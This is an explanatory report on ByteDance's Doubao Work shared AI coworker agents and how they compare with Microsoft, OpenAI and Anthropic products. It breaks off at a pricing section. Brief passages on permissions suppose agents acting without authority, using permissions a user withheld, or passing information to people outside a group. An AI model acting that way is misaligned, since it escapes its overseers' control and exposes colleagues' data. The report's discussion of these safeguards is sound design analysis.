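# ByteDance's Doubao Work AI coworkers: the December 2026 opening to enterprise customers

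## What ByteDance opened, and the terms needed to understand it

On 3 December 2026 the Chinese technology company ByteDance opened its AI coworker feature to all enterprise customers of Feishu, its workplace platform. The feature is part of Doubao Work, ByteDance's AI agent product for office work. A company can now create an AI agent that a whole team shares. The agent has its own name, department, reporting manager and permissions in Feishu, and it joins the organisation through an approval process, according to TechNode's *ByteDance opens Doubao Work’s AI coworkers to enterprise customers* (2026). New customers get a 14-day free trial. Selected companies had used a trial version, Doubao Work Partner, since September, and ByteDance says more than 1,000 companies have connected so far.

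### The company and its products

ByteDance, known outside China mainly as the operator of TikTok, has recently turned towards business customers. Its chief executive, Liang Rubo, told a company event in September that once agents become usable, they must be closely integrated with AI models and collaboration software, according to Yicai Global's *China’s ByteDance to Invest More in Enterprise Market as AI Agents Mature*. ByteDance owns all three, so this argument favours its own products.

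Doubao is ByteDance's AI brand, and most people in China know it as a chatbot app. In June 2026 the app had more monthly users than any other AI app in the country, according to QuestMobile figures in Caixin's *ByteDance Consolidates AI Office Tools Around Doubao* (2026). ByteDance launched Doubao Work, a separate product under the same brand, on 25 August 2026. By November it had more than eight million daily users, according to company figures in Yicai Global's *Tencent, ByteDance Tout AI Office App Gains as User Numbers Surge*. That number includes people who use Doubao Work alone, so it doesn't show how many work with a shared agent.

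Feishu combines chat, documents, meetings, calendars and approvals in one platform. An approval is a manager's electronic sign-off, for example on an expense claim. ByteDance began Feishu as an internal project in 2016 and now sells it to other companies. 吴 (2026), in *飞书 CEO 谢欣：飞书与豆包工作是 AI 时代的最优解*, names the carmakers NIO, Xpeng and Li Auto, Bosch, and the AI company DeepSeek among its customers. The December opening concerns Feishu, whose international version is called Lark. English-language reports often use "Lark" for the Chinese platform too. For example, Yicai Global's *ByteDance Launches Doubao Work as China's Tech Giants Pivot to Office AI* describes Doubao Work as integrated with "Lark".

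### How an agent works

An agent is an AI system that breaks a goal into steps and carries them out with software tools, whereas a chatbot stops after answering a question. ByteDance presented Doubao Work in similar terms in August. TechNode's *ByteDance launches Doubao Work with Feishu integration and 30-day free access* (2026) describes a product that breaks down goals, calls tools and keeps working through complex tasks.

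The core of such a system is a language model, a program that takes in text (and, in many current models, images) and produces text. On its own the model cannot open a file or send a message, so the software around it supplies a list of tools, such as "search the chat history" or "edit this document", with a short description of each. A user states a goal. The model produces a plan, or only a first step, and writes a request for one of the tools. The software runs that tool and returns the result to the model as text. The model then processes the result together with the goal and everything that has happened so far, and writes its next request. The cycle continues until the model writes that the goal is complete or that it needs a person's help, or until it reaches a limit.

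爱范儿's *豆包工作和飞书，把中国第一个团队Agent拉进了工作群* (2026) describes a small example from the Chinese technology site's own office. Its editors asked the September trial version to add a function to their home-made plug-in for laying out articles on WeChat, so that it could download an article as Markdown, a simple text format. In less than ten minutes, the agent unpacked the plug-in's archive, changed the code through a series of tool calls, packed the files up again and posted the new archive in the group chat. When colleagues found bugs, the agent asked for screenshots and screen recordings of the errors and then repaired the code.

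These steps are ordinary individually, but they are useful together because the outcome of each one determines the next, without a person in between. This also makes an agent riskier than a chatbot, because someone usually reads a chatbot's wrong answer before acting on it. An agent that opens the wrong file at the second step may edit it, send it to others and update a table before anybody looks.

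### Permission, memory, skill and business system

Companies limit that risk mainly through permissions, which are rules that set which data an account may read and which actions it may take. Permissions can be quite narrow. Nous Research's *Feishu / Lark Setup*, a guide for connecting a different agent to the platform, lists one permission for receiving and reading messages, another for sending them, and a third for opening the images, files and audio that users send. An account with only the first can follow a conversation but cannot post in it. Permissions can also limit an agent's role in weightier decisions. In an example from 钛媒体's *豆包开始卖AI同事* (2026), a commentary on the December opening, an agent that can draft a purchase order need not have the right to approve the purchase.

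Memory is information that an agent stores from earlier work and uses in later tasks. Editors at 爱范儿 told their agent to help without being asked whenever a certain kind of request came up again, and the instruction then appeared as an entry on the agent's management page. Three months later, their colleague Zhang (2026) described the renamed product more fully in *入职要老板审批，上班是个「e 人」，豆包工作 AI 同事让我们离不开了*. In Zhang's account, editors corrected the agent on house style and on how to handle model names, prices and test scores, so that it would apply the same rules next time. Staff can read and change these memories in a management console. The memories are more like a file of notes than a person's experience, and a wrong one stays until someone removes it.

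A skill is a saved set of instructions that lets an agent repeat a way of working. Memory might hold the fact that the sales team wants its figures in thousands of yuan, while a skill would hold the whole procedure for the weekly sales report, including which tables to open, what to compare, how to lay out the result and whom to send it to. Zhang explains that a team can turn a method it has tested into a skill for everyone. Neither idea is new at ByteDance. Yicai Global's *ByteDance's Feishu Updates OpenClaw-Style AI Agent* reports that an earlier Feishu agent, Aily, could already build up memory of a user's work and install certified skills. But Aily learned only about its own user. In a shared agent, one person's correction changes the results for everybody, even if the correction is wrong.

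The last term is business system, meaning company software outside the chat and document platform. A customer relationship management (CRM) system holds records of clients and sales. A manufacturing execution system (MES) tracks what a factory is producing. Retailers use other systems to manage orders and stock. Much of a company's work is completed in these systems. An agent confined to Feishu can read a message about a late delivery and summarise it, but a person still has to open the order system and change the date. ByteDance's shared agents can make such changes themselves if the company authorises the connection.

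### One meeting, with a personal agent and with a shared one

Doubao Work includes both personal and shared agents. A personal agent serves one user and acts with that user's permissions, while a shared agent serves several people and has its own account and permissions.

Suppose seven people meet about a product launch and agree on four tasks, each with an owner and a date. The project lead gives the transcript to her personal agent and asks for a task list. The agent drafts one from the transcript and two planning documents she has permission to open. She tidies the draft and pastes it into the group chat. A designer replies that his date is wrong. He can't correct the agent himself because the conversation is in the lead's account, so he has to ask her to do it. When he wants AI help with his own task, he has to explain the meeting to his own agent from the beginning. The next week the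 lead goes on leave, and her colleagues must either wait for her to return or start the follow-up again.

Sellers of personal agents like to show the first half of this story. The documentation for ChatGPT Work, a product of the American company OpenAI, describes a user who needs one more slide twenty minutes before a client meeting. The agent reads the client's files and a chat channel and delivers the slide in two and a half minutes. This saves the user time, but the user still has to tell colleagues whatever they need to know about the slide.

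If the launch team adds a shared agent to its group chat, anyone in the group can ask for the task list, and the agent posts it where all seven can read it. The designer can reply with the correct date, and the agent changes the entry. A marketing colleague who missed the meeting can ask what is still open and take over one of the tasks. When the lead goes on leave, the others can carry on in the same conversation. The product's early users report very similar functions. At 爱范儿, the trial version could attend a meeting in place of an absent colleague, answer questions about progress from the group's discussions, and post the conclusions, tasks and risks back to the group. Zhang adds that the December version can look up a project table during the meeting, then create the tasks and remind their owners as deadlines approach.

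The same language model could run both a personal agent and a shared one. They differ in who can give the agent instructions and whose permissions it uses, and permissions are the harder problem. As a personal agent, Doubao Work can draw on the chats, documents, minutes and calendar entries that fall within its user's own permissions, as 龙 reported in *字节加入企业办公Agent大战* at the August launch. In September ByteDance said more generally that an agent in Feishu always has the same permissions as the person using it, so it cannot obtain what that employee cannot see. But the same launch text, published in 财经网's *与豆包工作原生融合，飞书发布 8.0 版* (2026), also gives the shared agent its own identity, permissions and memory. These two statements are hard to reconcile for a shared agent without some further rule, because seven colleagues may have seven different sets of permissions, and the agent can match each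 person's only if it checks who is asking every time.

The editors at 爱范儿 found this useful in practice. In their main group, they asked their agent what people had discussed in another group, and it retrieved the answer. This can spare a team repeated explanations, but it can also pass information to someone who was never in the other group.

The lead checked her personal agent's list because nobody else could. When the list is shared, the team must also decide who checks it, and whose instruction the agent should follow if the designer and the lead give different dates.

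### ByteDance's reason for the product

上观新闻's *豆包工作向企业开放 “AI同事”，支持团队共用AI、协同开展工作* (2026) presents the shared AI coworker as a response to the limits of personal AI tools. Many employees already use such tools, it says, but faster individuals do not necessarily make a faster team, because handing over tasks and repeating explanations still slow the organisation down. Long stretches of the report match IT之家's *豆包工作向企业开放“AI同事”，支持团队共用智能体、协同开展工作* (2026) almost word for word, including the statement that the product's core aim is to advance teamwork and not to serve individuals. Both newsrooms were very probably working from ByteDance's launch text, so the reasoning is best read as the company's.

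An invented example shows why the complaint is plausible. Four people each put one hour into a document, and each of the three handovers takes four hours because the next person is busy or has to ask what the last one meant. The document takes 4 × 1 + 3 × 4 = 16 hours. If personal agents halve everybody's working time, the total falls to 14 hours, an eighth less. If something halves the handover time instead, the total falls to 10 hours, three eighths less. The result depends on how much of the total time goes to handovers. For a programmer who works alone all week, they hardly matter, and a personal agent would bring most of the benefit.

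钛媒体 makes the same point with the example of a retail chain restocking its shops. The shops report their stock, regional staff add up the figures, the purchasing department checks supply and other employees arrange delivery. A delay at any point holds up the rest. An agent with access to the stock, sales and supply systems might collect the figures itself, spot likely shortages and send a proposal to a manager for confirmation. The commentary presents this as something that could happen.

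OpenAI made this argument before ByteDance did, when it introduced shared agents for companies in April. Its *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026) also started from the observation that AI had "already helped people work faster on their own". In March, Feishu's chief executive, Xie Xin, still hoped that everyone would have their own smart working partner this year, according to CnTechPost's *ByteDance expands AI push with Feishu's answer to OpenClaw* (2026). ByteDance moved from one agent per employee to one agent per team in about six months.

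The claim that handovers use up much of the time individuals save is quite believable, but it does little to support the claim that a shared agent shortens those handovers. The agent could also add work if people have to check what it posts, undo a colleague's bad correction or read reminders they did not need. 钛媒体, which is broadly friendly to the product, warns that companies will not keep paying for an agent that uses up credits to write documents their staff could have written anyway. A fair test would measure the time from the end of a meeting to the completion of its tasks, with and without the agent, and count the hours people spend supervising it.

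## 2016 to August 2026: from Feishu to Doubao Work

Doubao Work combines two ByteDance products, Feishu and Doubao. Feishu began as a tool for the company's own staff, and Doubao began as a free assistant for the public. They belonged to separate parts of the company until the summer of 2026.

### Feishu and Doubao before the merger

ByteDance approved the Feishu project in 2016 and took three years to release it, while its consumer products usually took about three months. In a 2019 post, Liang Rubo called Feishu the product he had held back the longest (董, *飞书发布“豆包工作伙伴”，梁汝波现身发布现场*, 2026). Feishu's outside customers now include the toy maker Pop Mart, the hotpot chain Haidilao and the memory-chip maker CXMT.

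Feishu also told 董 that its annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of its active subscriptions, grew 2.5 times as fast in the first half of 2026 as a year earlier. This is hard to interpret without the 2025 growth rate, since growth could have risen from 4% to 10% or from 40% to 100%. Over 90% of new customers bought Feishu's AI products at the same time.

ByteDance launched Doubao in August 2023. A Taiwanese guide describes it as a free website and phone app for search, translation and, above all, pictures, up to 20 at a time. By June 2026 it had 382 million monthly users, up 172% from a year earlier, according to QuestMobile figures in Caixin (2026). By then ByteDance had made Doubao and Dola, its assistant for users abroad, its two main priorities for the year.

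In February Doubao was the exclusive AI partner of the Spring Festival Gala, China's big New Year television show, and its daily users reached 145 million. According to Yicai Global, Chinese internet companies then turned to office products because many of the users they had won with such campaigns soon left, and because every conversation with an AI model uses computing power, so more users mean higher bills. The second reason fits ByteDance better, since Doubao had nearly three times as many monthly users as a year earlier and losing users was unlikely to be its main problem.

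Chinese companies might pay where consumers don't, but this is uncertain. Zhang Fa'en, chief scientist at the enterprise AI supplier AInnovation, told Yicai Global that Chinese companies are not yet fully in the habit of paying for software subscriptions.

### The reorganisation of 30 July 2026

On Thursday, 30 July 2026, ByteDance announced that it would break up Feishu as a separate business. Caixin's *Tech Brief (July 31)* (2026) gives the main terms. Feishu's product team joined the team behind Doubao, while its marketing, sales and customer-service staff joined Volcano Engine, ByteDance's cloud computing business. Feishu's existing products and services would stay as they were. (Yicai Global later dated the reorganisation to "two months" before 15 September, but the gap was less than seven weeks.)

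Feishu had previously been one of six major units, each with a head who reported directly to Liang. Caixin reported that Zhao Qi, the executive in charge of Doubao, now leads the joint product organisation. Tan Dai, the head of Volcano Engine, leads the joint sales organisation, the Creativity Service Platform, which sells cloud services, AI models and software subscriptions to companies. Little changed at first for Feishu's customers, but one executive at ByteDance could now settle questions that concern both the agent and the platform, such as how Feishu's permissions should apply to an AI.

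On 24 August, one day before Doubao Work launched, ByteDance also moved the staff of TRAE, its AI coding product, and Coze, its platform for building agents, into the Doubao organisation. In *实测“豆包工作”*, 郝 and 高 (2026) credit TRAE's team with strengthening the new product's ability to operate a computer, and Coze's with its more than 200 skills and connectors (ready-made links to other software). 爱范儿's *实测豆包工作* (2026) notes that ByteDance had been rapidly adding work functions to the Doubao app for a month or two before it turned this "work mode" into a separate product. The merger can't have produced all of this in one day, so it probably formalised work that was already well under way.

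### Liang Rubo's argument for integration

Liang explained his reasons for these changes on 15 September, at the Feishu event where ByteDance also introduced Doubao Work Partner. According to Yicai Global, he counted four technological peaks in the past 50 years, spaced 15 to 20 years apart: personal computers, the web, mobile devices and AI. He considers AI by far the largest. Workplace collaboration has been a core use of computers since the first peak, and each shift has changed the form in which companies get it. He expects AI to do the same, so he wants agents, models and the working environment closely integrated.

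The history is too general to support this conclusion, but there is a practical case for it. The model determines how well an agent plans and interprets what it finds. The working environment supplies the tools and the facts of the job, such as who is responsible for what and what the last meeting decided. Without access to the company's chats, even an agent with a strong model depends on whatever background the user pastes in, and an agent with full access will still misinterpret the chats if its model is weak.

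None of this requires one company to own all three parts. 智东西's *深度体验豆包工作48小时，我发现通用Agent搞不定的企业场景，它有了新解法* (2026) reports that Doubao Work has connectors for DingTalk and WeCom, the workplace platforms of Alibaba and Tencent. The office agents of Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu also offer models from outside developers. One advantage of common ownership is that ByteDance's engineers can change both ends of the connection. Whether customers notice depends on how much better Doubao Work is inside Feishu than outside it.

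### What Doubao Work could do at launch

ByteDance released Doubao Work on 25 August as a desktop program and also offered it inside the Doubao app and Feishu. According to 钛媒体's *实测豆包工作*, users could choose between two ByteDance models, Doubao 2.1 Pro and Doubao 2.1 Turbo, or let the software choose. On the same day, 郝 and 高 gave it five tasks and checked the results, so their test is a good guide to the main functions.

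The testers first asked the agent to read every article in their cloud drive from the past three months, analyse the subjects and style, and build a portfolio website. It processed all 116 articles and gave each a card with a title, a one-sentence summary and subject labels. In spot checks, the testers found no summary or label that clearly contradicted its article. The links and layout worked, although the testers found the design rather conservative.

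Next the testers tried partial editing, which they rated highest of the five. A user selects one element of a page, document, table or slide and asks to change only that. Many AI tools rewrite the whole file instead and may spoil parts the user already liked. The testers asked for a new author introduction and a new label on the third article card, then compared the rest of the site screen by screen and found that nothing else had changed.

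In the third task, the agent had to use a browser to look up morning trains from Beijing to Shanghai on 5 September on the travel site Ctrip, and save their numbers, journey times and prices in a spreadsheet. All the entries matched the website. An agent can do this kind of work by finding a button or text field in an image of the screen, clicking or typing there, and checking a new image before the next step. It can also give the computer written commands. The visual method is useful for old company software that can be operated only through its screen, but it is slow, as 智东西 found when its tester had Doubao Work crop dozens of conference photos one at a time.

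The testers kept using their own browser and other programs while the agent looked up trains. *从“帮你想”到“替你做”* (李, 2026) reports that on Windows, Doubao Work can run in a separate virtual desktop and show its progress on a small card. The user can pause it, take over or go back to an earlier state, according to *豆包工作跳入AI办公“深水区”* (郑, 2026). Going back can restore a file, but it won't help much once a colleague has read a mistaken message.

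For the fourth task, the testers locked the computer and used a phone to tell the agent to sort a downloads folder. It put every file in the right place. The testers still considered phone control more of an emergency option and preferred the cloud computer, a virtual machine that runs in a data centre. Phone control requires the user's own computer to stay on. A task on the cloud computer continues after the user's computer is switched off, so it suits jobs that take hours, such as collecting data or monitoring the news.

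Finally, 郝 and 高 gave a job to several agents. They chose three of the 13 types of specialist and asked for a month's news about AI office tools, a set of criteria for comparing the tools and an outline for an article. A lead agent split the assignment among the others, and the interface showed what each agent was working on. The testers checked the news items and links in the outline and found nothing made up. ByteDance called these specialists "work partners" (工作伙伴), a confusing choice given the name of the September trial version. In August the partners worked within one user's task and did not join a team as members.

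### Where the early tests were too easy

Five successes out of five is a strong result for launch day, but the testers chose short tasks with answers they could check. Company tasks are often longer. If an agent completes each step correctly 95% of the time, and any failure ruins the job, it will finish a 20-step job about 36% of the time (0.95^20).

Test results from the same period suggest this was a real problem. 郑 reports on SaaS-Bench, a set of 106 business tasks that each involve several applications. Doubao 2.1 Pro, one of the models in Doubao Work, fully completed two of them (1.9%). The best model in the comparison, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, completed four. Models often completed part of a task, and the 14 tested passed 29.7% of the intermediate checks on average. SaaS-Bench tested the models, not Doubao Work itself, so the product may have done better or worse. Still, the results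 are a reason not to expect the launch-day success rate in a finance department.

Doubao Work could also make mistakes that are hard to see in a finished report. In October, DoNews' *WorkBuddy、豆包、千问、Kimi横评* tested it on 4,510 records about the shops of five drinks brands from January to September. A shop that stayed open throughout appeared nine times, once for each month. Doubao Work correctly distinguished the monthly records from the number of shops, but it missed duplicates within September, when 942 records covered only 940 shops. The error was small, but nobody could spot it from the final chart, and the same oversight in a list of payments could be expensive.

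### What a Feishu login added

The functions above don't depend on Feishu, except for the portfolio task, which 郝 and 高 treated as a test of the Feishu connection. When an employee signs in with a Feishu company account, the agent can also use the employee's chats, documents, meeting notes and calendar. 智东西 tested this on its own coverage of IFA, the Berlin electronics fair. Its tester asked for the progress of the projects in a group chat without naming a file.

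The agent first searched the company's stored knowledge but did not find the answer directly. It then searched for the chat by an approximate name, retrieved the messages and found links to a project plan and a scheduling table. It read the plan, listed the tables behind the second link and retrieved all their records, which showed the status of each article. It used the same data to write a weekly report, which it saved in Feishu. One reporter's article was at zero progress, so the tester asked the agent to remind the reporter, and it sent a message with the article's details.

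This is good evidence for the practical part of Liang's argument. The answer was in a table the tester had not mentioned, and the agent reached it only through a link in the chat. An agent outside Feishu would have needed the tester to find the table first, and finding it was most of the work.

Such a search covered only what the employee had permission to open, so if the employee couldn't open a salary table, the agent couldn't either. Sharing the agent's work also didn't give new readers access to the documents it linked to. When 爱范儿 had the agent build a portfolio from an editor's articles, the linked Feishu documents kept their old access settings.

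### Why it was still a personal agent

These connections meant the August version could affect a whole team, but each task still belonged to one person. In 爱范儿's test, the editor asked for a manager's opinion on the portfolio. The agent identified the manager from the company's staff information, wrote the message and marked it "sent by Doubao". The label showed that software had written the text, but the request was the editor's, and the agent had found the manager through the editor's account.

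Colleagues could share the agent's output and edit its documents together in Feishu, and 智东西's tester saved the method for checking article schedules as a skill for the whole team. But a colleague who used that skill would run it in a separate session with different permissions. A colleague who could not open the scheduling table would get a different report from the same instructions, or none at all.

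The squads of specialist agents did not change this either, because one user chose the members, set the goal and received the result. ByteDance had to add an agent to the group chat with its own account before the whole team could give it instructions, and it did so three weeks later.

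## September 2026: an agent with its own identity joins the team

ByteDance introduced the agent, Doubao Work Partner, in Beijing on 15 September 2026, together with version 8.0 of Feishu. Employees could add the Partner to a group chat much as they would add a colleague, and everyone in the group could give it work. Their employer set its permissions, abilities and usage once for all staff, so nobody had to configure a separate copy. 吴 lists proofreading documents, compiling weekly reports and analysing code among its tasks. ByteDance offered the Partner only to selected companies, which were to help develop it, and promised to open it to other customers gradually.

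Doubao Work also received an update. Its product head, Tong Yao, begged the audience to give it another chance, according to 智东西's *飞书8.0全面拥抱Agent，豆包工作伙伴发布，字节持续猛攻企业Agent* (2026), so the August version had presumably disappointed some users. An employee's conversations and finished files now appeared in both Doubao Work and Feishu. Doubao Work remained a personal agent, separate from the Partner.

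### What Feishu 8.0 changed for agents

In Feishu 8.0, an employee can search for an agent by name and add it to a group chat from the same menu as a human contact. Several agents can work together on a task in one group. An agent can also open in a document's sidebar to answer questions about the text or edit it.

The larger change was to the command-line interface (CLI), which lets a user or program operate software with written commands instead of buttons and menus. This suits a language model because it produces text. When Doubao Work looked up trains on a travel website in August, it had to operate a browser made for people. With a CLI, an agent writes one line, such as the command for adding someone to a shared knowledge base, which begins "lark-cli wiki members create" in 飞书's *lark-wiki*, a set of instructions for agents. Feishu carries out the command and returns the result as text.

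Feishu opened its CLI in March with 247 functions, and by September it had 767. Agents could now write documents, change tables, arrange calendars, search meeting minutes and start approval processes. At the launch, Feishu's chief executive, Xie Xin, also said that individual commands succeeded 95% of the time, up from 78%, and ran 39% faster.

The success rate is probably the most important of these numbers, because agents make many calls in a row. If a job needs ten calls and the agent never retries, the chance that all ten succeed rises from about 8% (0.78^10) to about 60% (0.95^10). Agents do retry, so the real gain is likely to be smaller. 智东西 reports the rates but not how Feishu measured them, and a rate for 247 functions may not be comparable with one for 767. A call can also succeed and still be wrong, for example by changing the wrong row of a table.

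### Whose permissions the agent uses

Each of these commands runs under some account, and the platform has to check what that account may do. This is straightforward for a personal agent. Microsoft's *Agent 365 Identity*, a guide for software developers, describes the usual procedure:

1. The agent receives a token, a kind of temporary digital pass, from the user who gives it a task.
2. It exchanges this token for access to the mail, calendar or files it needs.
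3. The platform checks the user's permissions and treats each request as if the user had made it.

The agent can therefore work with private material, such as the user's email, without special permission from an administrator. It also can't show the user anything they couldn't already open.

In a group chat it is less clear whose token the agent should use. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, had run into this problem with Claude Tag, its shared agent for the workplace chat platform Slack. The company's *Agent identity in Claude Tag* gives the example of three engineers and a product manager fixing a fault together. All four are directing the agent, and no one person's permissions would be right all the time. Agents also increasingly carry out scheduled tasks, sometimes long after the person who asked has logged off.

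A shared agent with permissions of its own works differently:

1. An administrator creates an account for the agent and gives it access to certain chats, documents and tools.
2. Somebody in the group gives it a task.
3. The agent sends its requests under its own account, and the platform checks that account's permissions, whoever asked.
4. The result appears under the agent's name.

Suppose a launch team has a schedule, a budget and a folder of design drafts. The designer can open the schedule and the drafts, the project lead can open all three, and the company has given the shared agent access to the schedule and the budget. If the designer asks his personal agent what the launch will cost, it can't open the budget. The shared agent can, so it may tell him. But if the lead asks the shared agent to comment on the drafts, it can't open them, even though she can.

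Anthropic accepts that an agent may have wider access than the person asking. If an administrator has given a Slack channel access to a code repository, a member who can't open the repository can still ask Claude to read it. To keep information from the wrong people, administrators can limit each channel's access to what its least-privileged member should see. This is safer but less useful, because the agent can then draw on little that this member couldn't have looked up.

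Anthropic also plans an additional check for companies with complicated access rules. A personal agent can use whatever the person asking may use, while a shared agent has its own permissions. With the check, a shared agent could use only what both it and the person asking may use. The designer could then ask it about the schedule but not about the budget. The check would apply only to the person asking, so if the lead asked about the budget in the group chat, the designer would still see the reply.

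Having its own account also lets the agent prepare a report every Monday even if the person who requested it is on leave. The company can review the agent's actions separately from those of its staff, and can end the agent's access everywhere by withdrawing one identity.

The difference between the two models suggests how to reconcile ByteDance's statements at the September launch. Its promise that an agent always has the same permissions as its user most likely refers to personal agents. 智东西 describes Doubao Work this way, with each employee's agent having the permissions of that employee's position. 爱范儿 reports that a company can separately set which chats, documents and tools the Partner may use. If so, ByteDance's assurance that an agent can't see what an employee can't see may not apply when the employee asks the Partner.

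A command in the Feishu CLI can run "as user" or "as bot", and some functions work with only one of these identities. According to 飞书, a bot can't use a department's ID to add the whole department to a knowledge base. If the user has insisted on the bot identity, the agent's instructions tell it to stop and explain the problem, and forbid it to switch silently to the user's identity. Otherwise the agent could use permissions that the user had told it not to use. But this safeguard works only if the language model follows the instructions.

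### Shared memory and shared skills

The Partner can use what it learns from one employee when it works for another. It stores information from group chats, documents and meetings. This does not require changing the language model, because the software can save short notes and give the relevant ones to the model with the next task.

DoNews' *豆包工作打出“团队Agent”牌，Workbuddy、千问会跟吗？*, a column published the day after the launch, considers this memory the more important part of the product. It argues that a team's experience is not lost when somebody leaves, and that the Partner can use it in other groups and projects. That is plausible for facts people have discussed in Feishu, such as why the team rejected a supplier, but the memory will help less with knowledge nobody wrote down or mentioned in a meeting.

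The agent's memory also needs boundaries. Anthropic's *How it works* explains that Claude Tag keeps notes for each Slack channel, and that every channel in the workspace can use notes from public channels. Anthropic's *Access bundle* adds that notes from a private channel stay in that channel's own store. ByteDance's September launch text has no comparable rule. It says only that the Partner remembers chats, documents and meetings and can reuse the team's skills and experience.

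A shared skill is more predictable when the agent has its own account. In the August version, each colleague ran a shared skill with their own permissions, whereas the Partner can run it with one set of permissions for everybody. But if the Partner lacks access to a table the skill needs, the report will be incomplete for the whole team.

### Acting without being asked

According to 智东西, the biggest difference between the Partner and older group-chat bots is that the Partner doesn't wait for instructions and can carry out its assigned duties as a team member would.

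A language model does nothing until some software runs it, so even an unprompted action needs a trigger, such as a time of day, a new message or a missed deadline. The software passes the event to the model with the agent's notes and instructions, and the model either acts or does not respond. *How Anthropic employees use Claude Tag* (Todorova, 2026) describes a similar process, in which Claude can follow a conversation and use the context, its memory and its standing instructions to decide when to take part. The Partner probably works in much the same way, since its stored memories included an instruction from 爱范儿's editors to help without being asked.

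Feishu product manager Zhai Lin introduced the Partner at the launch. In a demonstration, a Partner named Xiaofei (小飞) noticed a problem in a project, analysed it and fixed it on its own initiative. The Partner could also handle requests above the rank of the people in the chat by asking someone more senior in the company for permission or an answer, then reporting the reply to the group.

In August, Doubao Work could find the right manager, but only after an editor told it to ask for the manager's opinion. In September, the agent recognised on its own that it needed someone more senior. In many offices, an employee has to find out who can decide, write to that person, and pass on the answer, which is tedious. The agent can do all three, but the employee still has to wait for the person to decide.

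A stage demonstration can't show how often the agent chooses the right moment to ask for approval. It may act without authority if it asks too rarely, and managers may approve requests without reading them if it asks too often. It also matters whether an approval covers a single action or every similar action afterwards. Anthropic plans to let a Claude Tag user approve one sensitive action without permanently widening the agent's access.

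### The September test at 爱范儿

The most detailed early account of the Partner at work comes from 爱范儿, which published it on launch day. Its editors had early access, added the agent to their work groups and named it Ai君, roughly "Mr Ai".

The discussion that the Partner retrieved for the editors' main group came from a separate group for sharing tools. When the editors asked about the agent's permissions, it replied that it could read and answer messages in groups it had joined, write to the people and groups it could reach, and search the public web, so it had presumably joined both groups. This reply is weak evidence, though, because a language model can describe its own permissions incorrectly. The settings in the management console are a better guide.

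The editors also asked the Partner to find AI news every morning, judge whether each story was worth covering and how urgent it was, and improve its choices using their feedback. When somebody posted a link from the social network X, the agent read the post, summarised and rated it, and added it to the list of possible topics. 爱范儿 does not report how many of these suggestions became articles, so it is hard to tell how good the agent's news judgement was.

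The WeChat plug-in was a more demanding test. The Partner modified it in less than ten minutes and then debugged it. The work began with a poll in the group for ideas to improve the plug-in. The Partner recorded the request for a Markdown download as a new function, labelled "P2 candidate" (P2 is a priority level). One colleague disliked the plug-in's name, so the Partner also gathered opinions on a new one.

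The ten minutes covered only a first version, which had bugs. 爱范儿 does not say how long the repairs or the staff's testing took. A personal agent might have written the same code just as quickly, and the editors compare this part of the work to what Doubao Work does.

The shared agent helped more before and after the coding than during it. No editor had to gather ideas or pass on bug reports, because whoever found a bug could report it directly to the agent that had changed the code.

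The Partner also recorded promises that people made in the chat, reminded the person responsible when they were due, and followed up if nobody answered. These reminders are useful if the agent has understood who promised what, but it could easily mistake a polite "I'll have a look" for a commitment. 爱范儿 does not report how many reminders were false.

This is decent evidence that the Partner could save a small team from passing messages back and forth. But it is one team's experience, without a comparison group, and the editors were enthusiastic, concluding that Feishu and Doubao Work were already a step ahead.

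### Earlier products and the claim to be first in China

ByteDance's launch text calls the Partner the first team agent product in China ("国内首个团队智能体产品"). Outside China, other companies had already introduced products built on the same idea.

Microsoft (2025) announced its "agentic users" on 6 November 2025, ten months before the Partner, and planned to make them available from mid-November. They are AI agents with their own entries in a company's staff directory. Each has an email address, an account in the chat and meeting program Teams, and a place in the organisation chart. Microsoft described them as virtual colleagues that could take part in meetings and learn over time.

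Microsoft's *Entra agent users* explains that an agentic user can have a mailbox and join a Teams chat as a participant, which an ordinary software account can't. An agentic user has no password, and Microsoft ties it permanently to the agent software that created it and deletes it along with that software. Developers can have an agent act under its own identity or on behalf of a particular person. The agents' identities were still in preview, so Microsoft, too, announced its virtual colleagues before it considered them finished.

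OpenAI followed with its shared workspace agents in April 2026, and Anthropic released Claude Tag in beta for business customers on 23 June. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026) describes the product in terms very close to ByteDance's in September. Everyone in a Slack channel works with the same Claude, can see what it is doing and can continue where the last person stopped. Claude remembers relevant information from its channels. If a company turns on "ambient" behaviour, Claude also reports news and follows up on unfinished tasks without being asked.

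Claude Tag replaced an older Claude app for Slack, in which each user linked a personal account and the agent had no memory. Anthropic moved from personal agents to a shared one about three months before ByteDance did. Direct messages still normally run on the user's own account. Claude has a separate identity in each private channel and one identity shared across all public channels. According to Anthropic, Claude Tag was still in public beta in late November and worked only in Slack.

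Anthropic says its internal version of the agent creates 65% of its product team's code. This is the company's figure about its own product, and it does not measure how much sooner the team finishes its work.

Both 爱范儿 and DoNews say Feishu has an advantage because Slack is mainly a chat program. Companies that use Slack often keep their documents, tables and approvals in other firms' software, so Claude has to gather information from several places. Feishu keeps all of these in one system. This is a fair point against Claude Tag, but a weaker one against Microsoft, which also has its own chat, email, documents and file storage. Neither article compares the Partner with Microsoft's agents. DoNews says Claude was the first to explore team agents, although Microsoft's announcement came seven months before Claude Tag.

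However, ByteDance claimed only to be first in China, and its main Chinese rivals had taken other approaches. In August, Tencent's agent WorkBuddy became able to operate documents, calendars and other functions of WeCom, Tencent's workplace platform, when a user asked. Alibaba built its Qwen agent into the existing functions of DingTalk. A DoNews column argues that this improves the work process without adding an AI colleague to the team. The column is an opinion piece and repeats much of ByteDance's own description, but it supports the claim for these two rivals.

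Chinese companies could already connect other agents to Feishu. Xie told the September audience that Feishu had been the first Chinese messaging platform to connect to OpenClaw, an open-source agent that became popular early in 2026. A company with enough technical staff could probably have given such an agent a bot account and let a whole team use it, but the company would have had to set up the permissions and memory itself.

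ByteDance's claim is therefore reasonable if it means the first ready-made shared agent from a large Chinese supplier, with an identity and permissions that the customer can manage. The claim is doubtful if it covers any agent shared by a Chinese team. 爱范儿 more precisely describes the Partner as China's first product of the Claude Tag type, which also credits Anthropic with the approach that ByteDance followed.

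## Autumn 2026: pricing, sales and Chinese rivals

ByteDance began charging for its shared agents in November, while most companies were still waiting for access. 钛媒体, citing Feishu's help centre, reports that ByteDance gradually added the agents to the billing system of Doubao Work and Feishu. A company buys one pool of usage credits, called its AI quota, which its agents use up as they work.

### From one account per employee to a shared quota

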